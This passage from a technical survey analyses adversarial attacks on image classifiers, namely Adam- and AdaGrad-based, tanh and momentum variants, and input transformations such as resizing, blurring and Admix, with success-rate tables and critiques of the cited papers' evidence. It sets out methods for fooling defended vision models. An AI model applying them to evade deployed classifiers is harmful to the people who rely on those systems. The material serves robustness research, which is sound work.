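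At each step t, AB-FGSM divides the factor √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) by the sum of the factors so far rather than the sum over the whole attack. With its decay factors of 0.99 and 0.999, the first step is about fifteen times as long as the tenth. Its overall step rate is also tuned separately for each surrogate.

They considered the missing sign in AI-FGM a mistake and added it for their comparison, so their Adam baseline is a different attack from the one Yin and colleagues tested. With 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 16 and ten steps, the success rates included these:

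| Surrogate and target | MI-FGSM | Adam with a sign | AB-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 51.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Inception v4 to Inception v3 | 65.7% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 | 69.3% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-101 to Inception v3 | 61.4% | 58.2% | 69.3% |

On the surrogates themselves, all three attacks succeeded at least 98.6% of the time.

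AB-FGSM transfers better than MI-FGSM on every row, but none of that lead can come from the second moment. Adam with a sign (middle column) picks its direction almost exactly as MI-FGSM does, yet it trails MI-FGSM by 6.7 points on the first row and leads by 6.1 on the second. The two attacks use different step lengths, which take them to different images, where the gradients differ. Step lengths, perhaps along with implementation details, can therefore shift transfer by roughly as much as most of AB-FGSM's leads, and may explain them.

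On transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, Adam beat MI-FGSM by 6.4 points when the attack used the full update and trailed it by 6.7 points when the attack used only the update's sign. This suggests that AI-FGM's advantage depends on keeping the update's magnitudes, but the two figures come from different programs, and the sign version may have needed different step sizes.

AB-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM is less secure than it appears in the table. In a sweep over budgets for transfer from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, MI-FGSM stayed slightly ahead until the budget exceeded 17, but the main results for the same pair at a budget of 16 have AB-FGSM ahead by 51.2% to 46.0%. The lead also nearly disappears on the small images of CIFAR-10. When attacks combined all but one of the models and targeted the one left out, AB-FGSM averaged 66.3% on ImageNet, against 59.1% for MI-FGSM, but on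 CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 the averages were 77.9% and 77.8%.

### AI-FGTM and the tanh step

The Adam iterative fast gradient tanh method, AI-FGTM, replaces the sign with a smoother function. Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, argue that the sign discards information and makes perturbations larger than necessary, because it turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at 1 and −1 for large inputs but leaves small ones nearly unchanged. Their update is

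mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + μ₁ · ∇J(xₜ, y)
vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + μ₂ · (∇J(xₜ, y))²
xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · tanh(λ · mₜ₊₁ / (√vₜ₊₁ + δ))}

with μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1.9 and λ = 1.3. Both records are plain sums in which old entries never fade. In the two-pixel example, the third step is (0.89, 0.57) times the step size, where a sign step would be (1, 1).

Tanh does not preserve quite what the argument claims, because dividing by √v has already removed the size of each pixel's gradient. At the first step, the ratio has the same magnitude everywhere, so every pixel moves by 89% of the step size. After that, a pixel moves less if its gradients have been inconsistent across steps, not if they have been small.

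Zou and colleagues also drop the L1 normalisation, reasoning that the ratio replaces it. The ratio does so only partly, because it evens out differences between pixels but not between steps. If the second gradient in the example were ten times as large, the ratio after three steps would be (−0.54, 0.95). That single large gradient would move the first pixel down, whereas MI-FGSM would still move it up.

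The step size grows during the attack, from about 0.9 to 1.9 for a budget of 16 and ten steps. In AI-FGM, the step size shrinks instead. Both papers report gains from their Adam attacks, so resemblance to Adam can't justify either schedule.

For the experiments, Zou and colleagues used the 1,000 pictures from the NIPS 2017 competition. Their baseline, TI-DIM, was MI-FGSM with two additions: random resizing and padding of the picture, and a Gaussian blur applied to the gradient. They then introduced their changes one after another and averaged the results over six defended models:

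| Attack | Average success | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 82.0% | 10.46 |
| With tanh | 82.4% | 9.14 |
| With Adam | 83.6% | 9.20 |
| With tanh and Adam | 83.1% | 7.86 |
| With tanh, Adam and a smaller blur | 86.5% | 7.82 |
| With all of these and growing steps | 88.0% | 8.11 |

The first and last averages match their results for perturbations crafted on four ordinary surrogates at once.

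Tanh and Adam together contribute 1.1 of the six points gained. The smaller blur, 9 by 9 pixels instead of 15 by 15, adds 3.4, and the growing steps add 1.5. Adam adds 1.6 points by itself and 0.7 on top of tanh. These small gains may not come from the second moment, since switching to Adam also removed the L1 normalisation. If the version with Adam alone kept the sign function, the second moment had no effect on it. The experiment also lacks a version of TI-DIM with only the smaller blur, which might have produced much of the gain.

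The reduction in visible change is better supported. With tanh and Adam, the average change per pixel value fell by a quarter while success stayed about the same. Part of this reduction came from adding Adam to tanh, which lowered the average from 9.14 to 7.86, although the missing normalisation may have contributed to that drop. The shorter perturbations transferred about as well, which is also evidence that length alone doesn't determine transfer.

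Against the same six defences, the full method with one surrogate beat TI-DIM in every case, but by varying margins. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 46.5% to 53.8% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version), but only from 38.1% to 39.0% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. With four surrogates and three further defences, the average success rate rose from 70.4% to 80.7%. The full method also includes the smaller blur and the growing steps, so the ablation is a better guide to Adam's contribution. A 2026 re-test of AI-FGTM under common settings provides an independent check.

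Success on the surrogates is harder to judge because an appendix table that Zou and colleagues introduce as white-box results repeats transfer rates from the main experiment. They do show that computing the second moment takes almost no extra time. Crafting 1,000 perturbations on Inception v3 took 170.6 seconds with their method and 172.8 with TI-DIM.

### ABI-FGM and cropping

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance*, combine AdaBelief with an L2-normalised step. Their attack, ABI-FGM, normalises each gradient by its L1 norm, corrects m and s for starting at zero, and computes

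rₜ = mₜ / √(sₜ + δ)
xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · rₜ / ‖rₜ‖₂}

The printed formula has no sign function, so AdaBelief's scaling can affect the perturbation. But this formula cannot be exactly what produced the results, because its step size is ε/T, or 1.6, without the factor √N in AI-FGM. For a 299 by 299 pixel image, each step would change the pixel values by only about 0.003 on average, and ten steps by at most 0.03. The code presumably included the missing factor.

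The constant δ can also largely cancel the effect of the second moment. As with NI-FGSM's look-ahead, dividing by the L1 norm makes the gradient's entries tiny, and their squares are near 10⁻¹¹. If δ were 10⁻⁸, as in AI-FGM, it would outweigh nearly all the values of s. The denominator would then be almost the same for every pixel, and the attack would reduce to first-order momentum with an L2 step. The second moment has a substantial effect only if δ is far smaller or the program scales the gradients differently. Zou and colleagues' plots of accumulated gradients show many values beyond 1 and −1, which suggests that some programs do scale them differently.

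The main experiment used Inception v3 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 16 and ten steps. Yang and colleagues tested their second idea, cropping, on both optimisers. At each step, the attack averages the gradients over five copies of the picture, each with up to 20 pixels of its width and height randomly cropped and replaced by padding. These were the success rates:

| Target model | MI-FGSM | ABI-FGM | MI-FGSM with cropping | ABI-FGM with cropping |
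|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 48.8% | 50.1% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 46.8% | 47.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.3% | 40.5% | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) | 15.8% | 18.0% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (four-model ensemble) | 14.6% | 17.3% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 7.5% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

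Both attacks fooled the surrogate every time without cropping and more than 99% of the time with it.

Without cropping, ABI-FGM beats MI-FGSM by 0.5 to 2.7 points. NI-FGSM, which has no second moment, beats ABI-FGM on all three ordinary targets, reaching 54.2% on Inception v4, but does worse on all three adversarially trained ones. Cropping alone raises MI-FGSM by 35 points on Inception v4. When both MI-FGSM and ABI-FGM use cropping, AdaBelief adds 3 to 4 points on the adversarially trained models and has little effect or hurts on the others. The second moment accounts for at most this 3 to 4 point gain, and some or all of it may come from the change from a sign step to an L2 step.

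The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 97.3%, for an attack that combines AdaBelief and cropping with several other input transformations. That average covers seven models, including the four surrogates used to craft the attack. On the other three, which are adversarially trained, the attack averages 95.3%, against about 90% for a similar combination with Nesterov momentum and no cropping. Both combinations average gradients over five scaled copies of the picture per step, but the AdaBelief one also crops the copies and chooses their scales at random, so the five-point difference includes the effects of those changes.

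## Adaptive scaling with a convergence proof

The Adam-based attacks were designed mainly to improve transfer. Other researchers scale each pixel's step to prove convergence, meaning that the surrogate's loss approaches its highest value within the budget as the number of steps grows. The proofs usually assume a concave loss, which is shaped like a single hill, so an attack that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. (Optimisation texts minimise the negative of the loss and call the same problem convex.) I-FGSM and MI-FGSM can both fail to converge even on a concave loss.

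### Sign steps on a simple hill

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example with two variables and exact gradients. In an attacker's terms, let p and q be two pixels' distances from their best values, with the loss

J = −0.5 · |p + q| − |p − q|

The loss reaches its maximum of 0 at p = q = 0. At p = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5). A sign step lowers p and raises q by the same amount, so p + q stays at 2. Once q exceeds p, the gradient is (0.5, −1.5) and the next step goes back the other way. The attack keeps crossing the ridge where p = q, and its loss never rises above −1, whatever the step sizes. On the ridge itself the gradient is ambiguous, so the example uses the gradient from one side or the other. A step proportional to the gradient would lower p three times as much as it raised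 q, so p + q would shrink.

Accumulated gradients get MI-FGSM out of this trap. The two gradients normalise to (−0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75), which add up to (−0.5, −0.5), so both pixels move towards their best values. But MI-FGSM fails on the earlier one-pixel loss, −|x − 2.5|. With a budget of 6, μ = 1 and a step size of 6/T, the attack ends at 5 after six steps. With 600 steps of 0.01, it accumulates 250 positive gradients on the way to the peak, and it takes 250 negative ones to cancel them. The attack therefore overshoots to 5 before turning back, and ends at about 4. Smaller steps don't reduce the overshoot, while plain I-FGSM ends within 0.01 of the peak.

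These failures don't rule out every sign attack. Karimireddy and colleagues restore convergence by storing what each sign step leaves out and adding it to the next gradient. They also note that sign steps can converge without this correction if the loss is smooth and the gradients are accurate enough. An attacker's gradients are exact, but many networks have losses with kinks, which aren't smooth.

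Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, prove convergence for an attack that uses both momentum and the sign. At each step, the attack moves a fraction γ of the way towards a corner of the permitted box:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ · (x + ε · sign(mₜ) − xₜ)

Here x is the clean image and m is a running average of gradients. Repeatedly mixing the current image with corners lets a pixel settle anywhere in the box. For a smooth loss, even one with many peaks, the attack approaches a stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small permitted change raises the loss. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. On a concave loss, every stationary point is a maximum. Chen, Zhou and colleagues concede that networks are not smooth in general, but cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common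 type of layer, makes them smoother. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) gives the same proven rate with and without momentum.

### Momentum that depends on the gradients

Convergence proofs for momentum methods often require the weight on past movement to change steadily. Some proofs need it to fall towards 0 and others need it to rise towards 1, while most users keep it constant. Long, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), instead compute the weight from the gradients. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, also drops the sign:

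xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · ∇J(xₜ, y) / √vₜ + bₜ · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)}
bₜ = sₜ₋₁ / (sₜ + 1), with sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

Here v is the average of all squared gradients so far, and the last term repeats part of the previous movement. The experiments use λ = 0.6. If the gradient's L1 norm stays at 10, the weight b is 1.11 at the second step and 0.56 at the tenth. If the norm stays at 1, the weights at those steps are 0.48 and 0.09. The weight tends to decrease over time, but a change in the gradient's norm can raise or lower it at any step.

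The formula for b looks arbitrary, but it simplifies the mathematics. Let zₜ = xₜ + sₜ₋₁ · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁), a point further along the last movement. If the step size is α/((sₜ + 1)√t) and no pixel is clipped, the update reduces to

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (α/√t) · ∇J(xₜ, y) / √vₜ

This is a scaled gradient step without momentum. Since s shrinks towards zero, x and z draw together.

Long and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the gap between the maximum loss and the current loss, added up over all T steps. For a concave loss, the regret grows no faster than √T, so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Earlier bounds for Adam-type methods with constant momentum were looser by a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires a shrinking step size, but the experiments used a constant one, so the proof doesn't cover the attack they tested.

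AdaMSI-FGM had a higher success rate than MI-FGSM on six of the 12 pairs of surrogate and ordinary target, the same rate on one and a lower rate on five. On the 12 pairs with an adversarially trained target, its rate was always higher, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. But it fooled all four surrogates slightly less often than MI-FGSM did. On ResNet-101, for example, its rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.3% for MI-FGSM. The convergence proof evidently did not make the attack stronger on the model it was optimising against. The paper's plot of the surrogate's loss shows an advantage over I-FGSM but does not include MI-FGSM.

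### AdaGrad as an attack

AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each entry of the gradient by the root mean square of that entry over all steps so far. Tao and colleagues point out that I-FGSM does the same using only the current gradient g, because sign(g) = g/√(g²). Replacing g² with its average over all steps so far turns I-FGSM into AdaGrad, which also shrinks its steps in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number.

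AdaGrad can escape the two-pixel trap. After the same number of gradients from each side of the ridge, both pixels have a root mean square gradient of about 1.12. The scaled gradients are then (−1.34, 0.45) and (0.45, −1.34), which add up to a step towards the top.

*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) reports an AdaGrad attack that more than doubled the transfer success of I-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Inception v4 as the target, a budget of 16 and ten steps, success rose from 21.2% to 45.7%, about level with MI-FGSM's 44.0%. In the 2025 experiments by Tao and colleagues, AdaGrad added only 0.8 points with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the target and a budget of 8.

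Step length probably explains much of the difference. The 2023 attack used a tuned step size of 1/16, which made its first step ten times as long as I-FGSM's if pixels ran from 0 to 1, or five times if they ran from −1 to 1. In the 2025 tests, both attacks used a step size of ε/10. The 2023 tests also included a version that scaled all pixels by the same number, based on the average gradient norm. With its own tuned step size, it reached 42.3% on Inception v4, so scaling each pixel separately added just 3.4 points. On an adversarially trained Inception v3 (the three-model version), using the same scale for all pixels did better, at 10.8% against 9.2% for separate scaling.

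### How AdaMI scales momentum

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), Tao and colleagues apply the same idea to MI-FGSM. Their attack, AdaMI, divides the accumulated gradient by a running root mean square of its own earlier values:

gₜ₊₁ = μₜ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁
vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²
xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ)}

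The first line is the same as in MI-FGSM. In the second line, AdaMI squares the accumulated gradient g, whereas Adam would square the current gradient. The "adaptive matrix" in the title is a diagonal matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal.

When β = 0, the second line becomes v = g². The constant δ, at 10⁻²⁰, is negligible because the squared entries of a normalised gradient are near 10⁻¹¹. If we ignore δ, the step direction is g/√(g²), which is the sign of g, so AdaMI with constant μ and α is identical to MI-FGSM.

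The earlier two-pixel sequence shows the effect of a positive β. The table uses β = 0.5, μ = 1 and a step size of 1/√t:

| Step | Record g | MI-FGSM's step | g/√v | AdaMI's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0.94, 1.40) | (0.66, 0.99) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (1.25, 0.75) | (0.72, 0.43) |

AdaMI ends at (2.80, 2.83), close to MI-FGSM's (3, 3). Given the same record, both attacks move every pixel in the same direction but by different distances. In the third step, AdaMI moves the second pixel less than the first because the second pixel's record has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4.

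The first step is 1/√(1 − β) times as long as MI-FGSM's, or 3.16 times when β = 0.9, because v starts at zero and the algorithm, unlike Adam, doesn't correct for this. At that value of β, a pixel with a constant gradient would reach its limit on the seventh of ten steps, even though the step size shrinks. With MI-FGSM, it would reach the limit on the tenth. Comparing AdaMI with MI-FGSM therefore tests a change in step length as well as the scaling of individual pixels.

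Tao and colleagues also tested AdaMI-G, which divides the record by the root mean square of the gradients rather than of the records. If a pixel's normalised gradient is 1 at each of ten steps, its record grows from 1 to 10. Dividing the final record by the root mean square of the gradients, as AdaMI-G does, gives 10, while dividing it by the root mean square of the ten records, as AdaMI does, gives 1.6. Scaling by the record keeps AdaMI's steps from growing with the momentum.

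### The theorem and the ten-step attack

The theorem for AdaMI assumes a concave loss, a step size of α/√t and a decay factor of μλ^(t−1), with λ below 1. The gap between the maximum loss and the loss at the average of the images visited then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps. No method that uses only gradients can improve on this rate for concave losses in general. Long and colleagues and Tao, Bao and colleagues had already proved that momentum attacks converge for convex problems, and the Frank-Wolfe attack had a convergence proof for smooth losses. Tao and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AdaMI may be the first momentum attack with guaranteed convergence for convex problems.

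Concavity is a strong assumption, because it fails even for logistic regression. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the true class, a linear function of the pixels. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at −2. If it were concave, its value at 0 would be at least 1.13, the average of the other two. Tao and colleagues argue that one can intuitively assume local concavity, especially in a small box, because a successful attack raises the loss. However, the logistic loss also rises throughout the attack, even though it is convex.

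The theorem's bound also applies only to the average image, whereas AdaMI returns the last one. Returning the average instead would weaken the perturbation, because the average change of a pixel that moves steadily in one direction is only about half its final change.

For the usual ten steps, the guarantee has no practical force. Tao and colleagues prove the result in full only for a version without the scaling, then sketch the extension. The bound for the simpler version includes these two terms, where D is the largest distance between two permitted images:

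D² / (2α√T) and μD² / (2α(1 − λ)²T)

The experiments use λ = 0.999, so the factor 1/(1 − λ)² is a million. If μ = 1, the second term exceeds the first until T reaches 10¹², and even with a tighter estimate, the first term would take hundreds of millions of steps to catch up. In a ten-step attack, the decay factor falls by less than 1%, so the momentum is almost the same as MI-FGSM's.

Even reaching the maximum of the surrogate's loss wouldn't ensure transfer, because the proof does not involve the target. Tao, Bao and colleagues observed this with AdaMI-FGM, an earlier attack that combined AdaGrad scaling with a small amount of momentum. It raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM did, but transferred better on only six of 12 pairs with an ordinary target and on none of the 12 with an adversarially trained one. They concluded that solving the attacker's optimisation problem accurately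 does not imply better transfer.

### Results with ResNet-34 as the surrogate

The main experiment by Tao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and ten steps. They chose β by a search that considered both transfer and visibility. AdaNCS applies AdaMI's scaling to NCS, the neighbourhood sampling attack. The table gives success on Inception v3 and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from clean pictures, where lower is closer:

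| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 11.7 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI-G | 37.8% | 37.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 34.6 |
| NCS | 62.8% | 60.7 |
| AdaNCS | 64.5% | 63.5 |

Inception v3 is the safest target to compare, because the paper lists some identical results under DenseNet-121 in one table and VGG-16 in another.

Momentum adds 16.2 points to I-FGSM, about ten times the further 1.6 that AdaMI's scaling adds. On 1,000 pictures, 1.6 points is a net difference of 16 pictures, and part of it may come from the longer early steps. AdaMI-G gets 1.0 of the 1.6 points by scaling with past gradients, which leaves 0.6 for the new way of scaling.

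The small gain does not hold for every surrogate. With Inception v3 still the target, AdaMI raised MI-FGSM's success by 0.8 points when the surrogate was VGG-16. Among three surrogates that use attention, it raised success by 0.6 points with ViT-S and 1.1 with Visformer-S, but lowered it by 1.1 with Swin-T. The scaling helped NCS more consistently, adding 1.7 to 4.5 points with each of the five surrogates. For the other sampling attacks, the gains with ResNet-34 as the surrogate were 0.6 points for VMI-FGSM, 0.5 for EMI-FGSM and 0.4 for PGN.

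The gain was much larger in a test on Chinese traffic signs. Perturbations from ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 on 23.9% of signs with MI-FGSM and 32.3% with AdaMI, but the rates on ResNet-101 were only 8.2% and 9.5%. In another test, Tao and colleagues attacked three Inception-type networks together. AdaMI raised the success rate on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 31.7% to 34.5%, but on an adversarially trained Inception v3 both attacks succeeded 48.0% of the time.

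AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM, but both attacks fooled ResNet-34 on every picture, so AdaMI could not improve on MI-FGSM's white-box success rate. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaMI's gains are sometimes marginal and that transfer depends on more than optimisation. AdaMI needs little extra computation, taking 23.8 seconds compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM.

### Are the changes harder to see?

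AdaMI has a 14% higher, and so worse, FID than MI-FGSM at the same per-pixel budget (34.6 versus 30.3), although the abstract credits the scaling with better imperceptibility. AdaMI does better only than AdaMI-G, which has an FID of 37.3. Elsewhere in the paper, Tao and colleagues describe AdaMI's imperceptibility as "nearly equivalent" to MI-FGSM's, which is closer to the evidence. FID compares two sets of pictures, not each picture with its original, so it can't show whether a person would notice the changes.

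The increase also affects how to read the 1.6-point gain. FID rises by about 1.1 for each extra point of success when going from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM, and by about 2.7 when going from MI-FGSM to AdaMI. As with the sampling attacks, a fair test would raise MI-FGSM's budget until its FID matched AdaMI's 34.6. It should also include a version of MI-FGSM that uses AdaMI's average step length at each step, so that any remaining gain would come from treating pixels differently.

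## Momentum combined with differentiable input transformations

An attacker can also keep the momentum rule unchanged and transform the image before computing each gradient. At each step, the attack resizes, darkens or otherwise alters the current image, computes the surrogate's gradient on the altered copy, and backpropagates it through the transformation to the original pixels. Most published success rates for these transformations already include momentum. Testing whether the two gains add up requires four versions of the attack: with neither, with momentum alone, with the transformation alone, and with both.

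### Carrying a gradient back to the original pixels

With a transformation T, the attack raises J(T(x), y) instead of J(x, y). If every pixel of the altered picture is a weighted sum of original pixels, then T(x) = Ax for some matrix of weights A, and the chain rule gives

∇ₓJ(Ax, y) = Aᵀ · ∇J(u, y), with the gradient on the right taken at u = Ax

The transposed matrix Aᵀ sends each entry of the gradient back to the pixels that contributed to it, with the same weights.

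Suppose a picture has two pixels in a row, (40, 80). T inserts their average, giving (40, 60, 80), and then adds a black pixel on the left, giving (0, 40, 60, 80). Suppose the surrogate's gradient on this longer row is (0.5, 0.2, −0.6, 0.1). The black pixel doesn't depend on the picture, so its 0.5 has no effect on the original pixels' gradient. The inserted pixel is half of each original pixel, so each gets half of −0.6. The original pixels end up with 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. A sign step therefore lowers both, even though the entries for the two copied pixels were positive.

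The attack applies this step to the original picture and never outputs the transformed one. The transformation T has to be differentiable. This rules out rounding, for example, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. T can be random, because once the program has drawn a size and a position, T is a fixed matrix for that step.

### Random resizing and padding

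*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* introduced the diverse inputs method. With probability p, usually 0.5, the attack enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size below 330 pixels and randomly pads it with zeros to 330×330. Otherwise it uses the image unchanged. Each step still needs only one gradient.

The idea comes from model training, where randomly changing the training images helps prevent overfitting. A perturbation that works at several sizes and positions is less likely to depend on the surrogate's exact response to one grid of pixels. Rotation and flipping also worked, but resizing with padding transferred best. Raising p improves transfer but lowers white-box success somewhat, since at p = 1 the attack never uses the unaltered image.

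Resizing and padding was originally a defence, and the runner-up in the 2017 defence track used it. Adding it to the competition's momentum attack raised the attack's success rate against the runner-up's defence from 45.7% to 69.8%. Against TSAIL's denoiser, which works differently, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

### A blur in place of shifted copies

Defended models often rely on different parts of a picture from ordinary models, as Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, illustrate with heat maps. A perturbation that depends on exact positions in the surrogate may therefore fail on them. Their attack maximises a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

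maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one dimension and j in the other, each by at most k pixels in either direction. With k = 7, there are 225 copies. To avoid computing 225 gradients, the attack treats the gradient as nearly the same array of numbers for every shifted copy. Undoing the shifts and adding the results then amounts to blurring a single gradient with a kernel of weights.

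If three neighbouring gradient entries are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle entry becomes 0.15 − 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.175, so a sign step raises that pixel instead of lowering it.

Translation invariance, the usual name for this method, doesn't explain why it works. If shifts had no effect on the loss, the gradient would move with the picture and undoing the shift would give back the original gradient, so averaging over the copies would change nothing. The shortcut relies instead on the gradient staying in place while the picture moves. Dong, Pang and colleagues checked that the average loss varies smoothly for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't test the assumption about gradients. It seems safer to treat the blur as a smoothing rule and judge it by its results.

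With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, the blur raised average success against eight defences from 11.8% to 24.8% for FGSM and from about 14% to 30% for ten-step MI-FGSM. Blurred FGSM beat unblurred MI-FGSM on all eight, even though it uses only one gradient. The experiment left out I-FGSM because I-FGSM transfers poorly, so the results can't separate the effect of momentum from that of taking ten steps.

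Kernels that give less weight to larger shifts did better than a uniform one, and the success rate levelled off at a kernel size of 15 by 15. For ordinary targets, Dong, Pang and colleagues used a 7 by 7 kernel, which improved MI-FGSM on all 20 pairs of surrogate and target, though often only slightly. For attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the success rate rose from 47.1% to 52.4%.

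### Scaled copies and Admix

The scale-invariant method, by Lin and colleagues, averages the gradients on five copies of the picture, x, x/2, x/4, x/8 and x/16, each darker than the one before if black is 0. Lin and colleagues regard the copies as an easy substitute for extra surrogates, because a network that first halves its input is a different function of the picture.

They found that the average loss of four networks stayed about the same when they multiplied the pixel values by any factor from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy is scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), which is below that range. As with shifts, exact invariance would make the method useless. If J(x/2, y) equalled J(x, y) for every picture, the chain rule would give ½∇J(x/2, y) = ∇J(x, y), and all five copies would contribute the same gradient. The method can only help where the copies have similar losses but different gradients.

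Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint second picture to the scaled copies:

x̃ = γ · (x + η · x′)

Here x′ is a random picture from another class, η is 0.2 and γ takes the five values 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16. If a pixel is 100 in the original and 200 in the other picture, their mixture is 140, and its value in the five scaled copies ranges from 140 down to 8.75. The loss still uses the original picture's label. With three added pictures and five scales, each step needs 15 gradients. Setting η to 0 gives the scale-invariant method.

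Admix is a variation on mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Using mixup itself in an attack cut success on the surrogate, Inception v3, from 100% to 71.8% and barely changed transfer to Inception v4, which rose from 43.6% to 44.2%.

Wang, He and colleagues compared all four transformations with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. Every attack used momentum:

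| Transformation | Gradients per step | Success on Inception v4 | Success on Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 1 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Translation (blur) | 1 | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| Diverse inputs | 1 | 64.3% | 19.9% |
| Scale | 5 | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 39.0% |

Admix's lead over the scale method doesn't come only from its extra gradients. With one added picture, Admix computes five gradients per step, the same as the scale method, and already transfers better. Transfer improved with each added picture up to three.

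Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the added picture moves the input closer to the boundary with another class, where gradients give a better direction. To test this, they replaced mixing with CutMix, which pastes a patch of the other picture over the original. CutMix did better than the scale method on ordinary targets and worse than it on adversarially trained ones, and was much less successful than Admix on both. They take this as support for their explanation, but CutMix also covers part of the original picture, which could explain its lower success.

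### The order of operations in the momentum loop

The transformations work at different points in a step, so an attacker can use several at once. Lin and colleagues give an algorithm that combines scaling, resizing and blurring with NI-FGSM. With ordinary momentum instead of the look-ahead, each step computes

ḡ = W ∗ (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓJ(T(Sᵢ(xₜ)), y)

and then uses ḡ as MI-FGSM uses the current gradient. Sᵢ makes the i-th of m scaled copies, T resizes and pads it at random, and W ∗ stands for the blur. For Admix, Sᵢ also mixes in the second picture.

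The blur is the only one of the four that acts on the gradient rather than the image. It is linear, so blurring each gradient before accumulating it gives the same result as blurring the accumulated gradient, apart from small differences in how normalisation weights the steps. In effect, momentum averages gradients over steps, while the blur averages them over neighbouring pixels.

Without momentum, each step of an attack with random resizing follows the gradient for a single random size and position. With μ = 1, the tenth step follows a sum over ten random draws, so an unrepresentative draw matters less. This is some reason to expect momentum and random resizing to reinforce each other.

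Adding more transformations doesn't help against every target. When Wang, He and colleagues added the blur to Admix with diverse inputs, the success rate rose from 52.2% to 72.2% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version) but fell from 90.5% to 89.0% on Inception v4.

An attacker can also learn the transformation instead of choosing it in advance. If T has adjustable parameters φ, the chain rule gives gradients for φ as well as for the pixels. The attack can use them to look for the alteration that most weakens the current perturbation, and then strengthen the perturbation against it:

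maximise over x′ the minimum over φ of J(T_φ(x′), y)

T must be restricted here because an unrestricted transformation could undo the perturbation. Searching for φ also requires extra gradient computations. The two comparisons below don't include a learned transformation, so they don't measure how much momentum adds to one.

### The first test with and without momentum

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* tested attacks with momentum, diverse inputs, both, and neither on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation budget of 15 and about 19 steps. The last column below shows how far the gain in success rate from using both exceeds the sum of the gains from using each alone. All gains are measured against the attack that uses neither.

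| Surrogate and target | Neither | Diverse inputs | Momentum | Both | Joint gain minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% | +6.6 |
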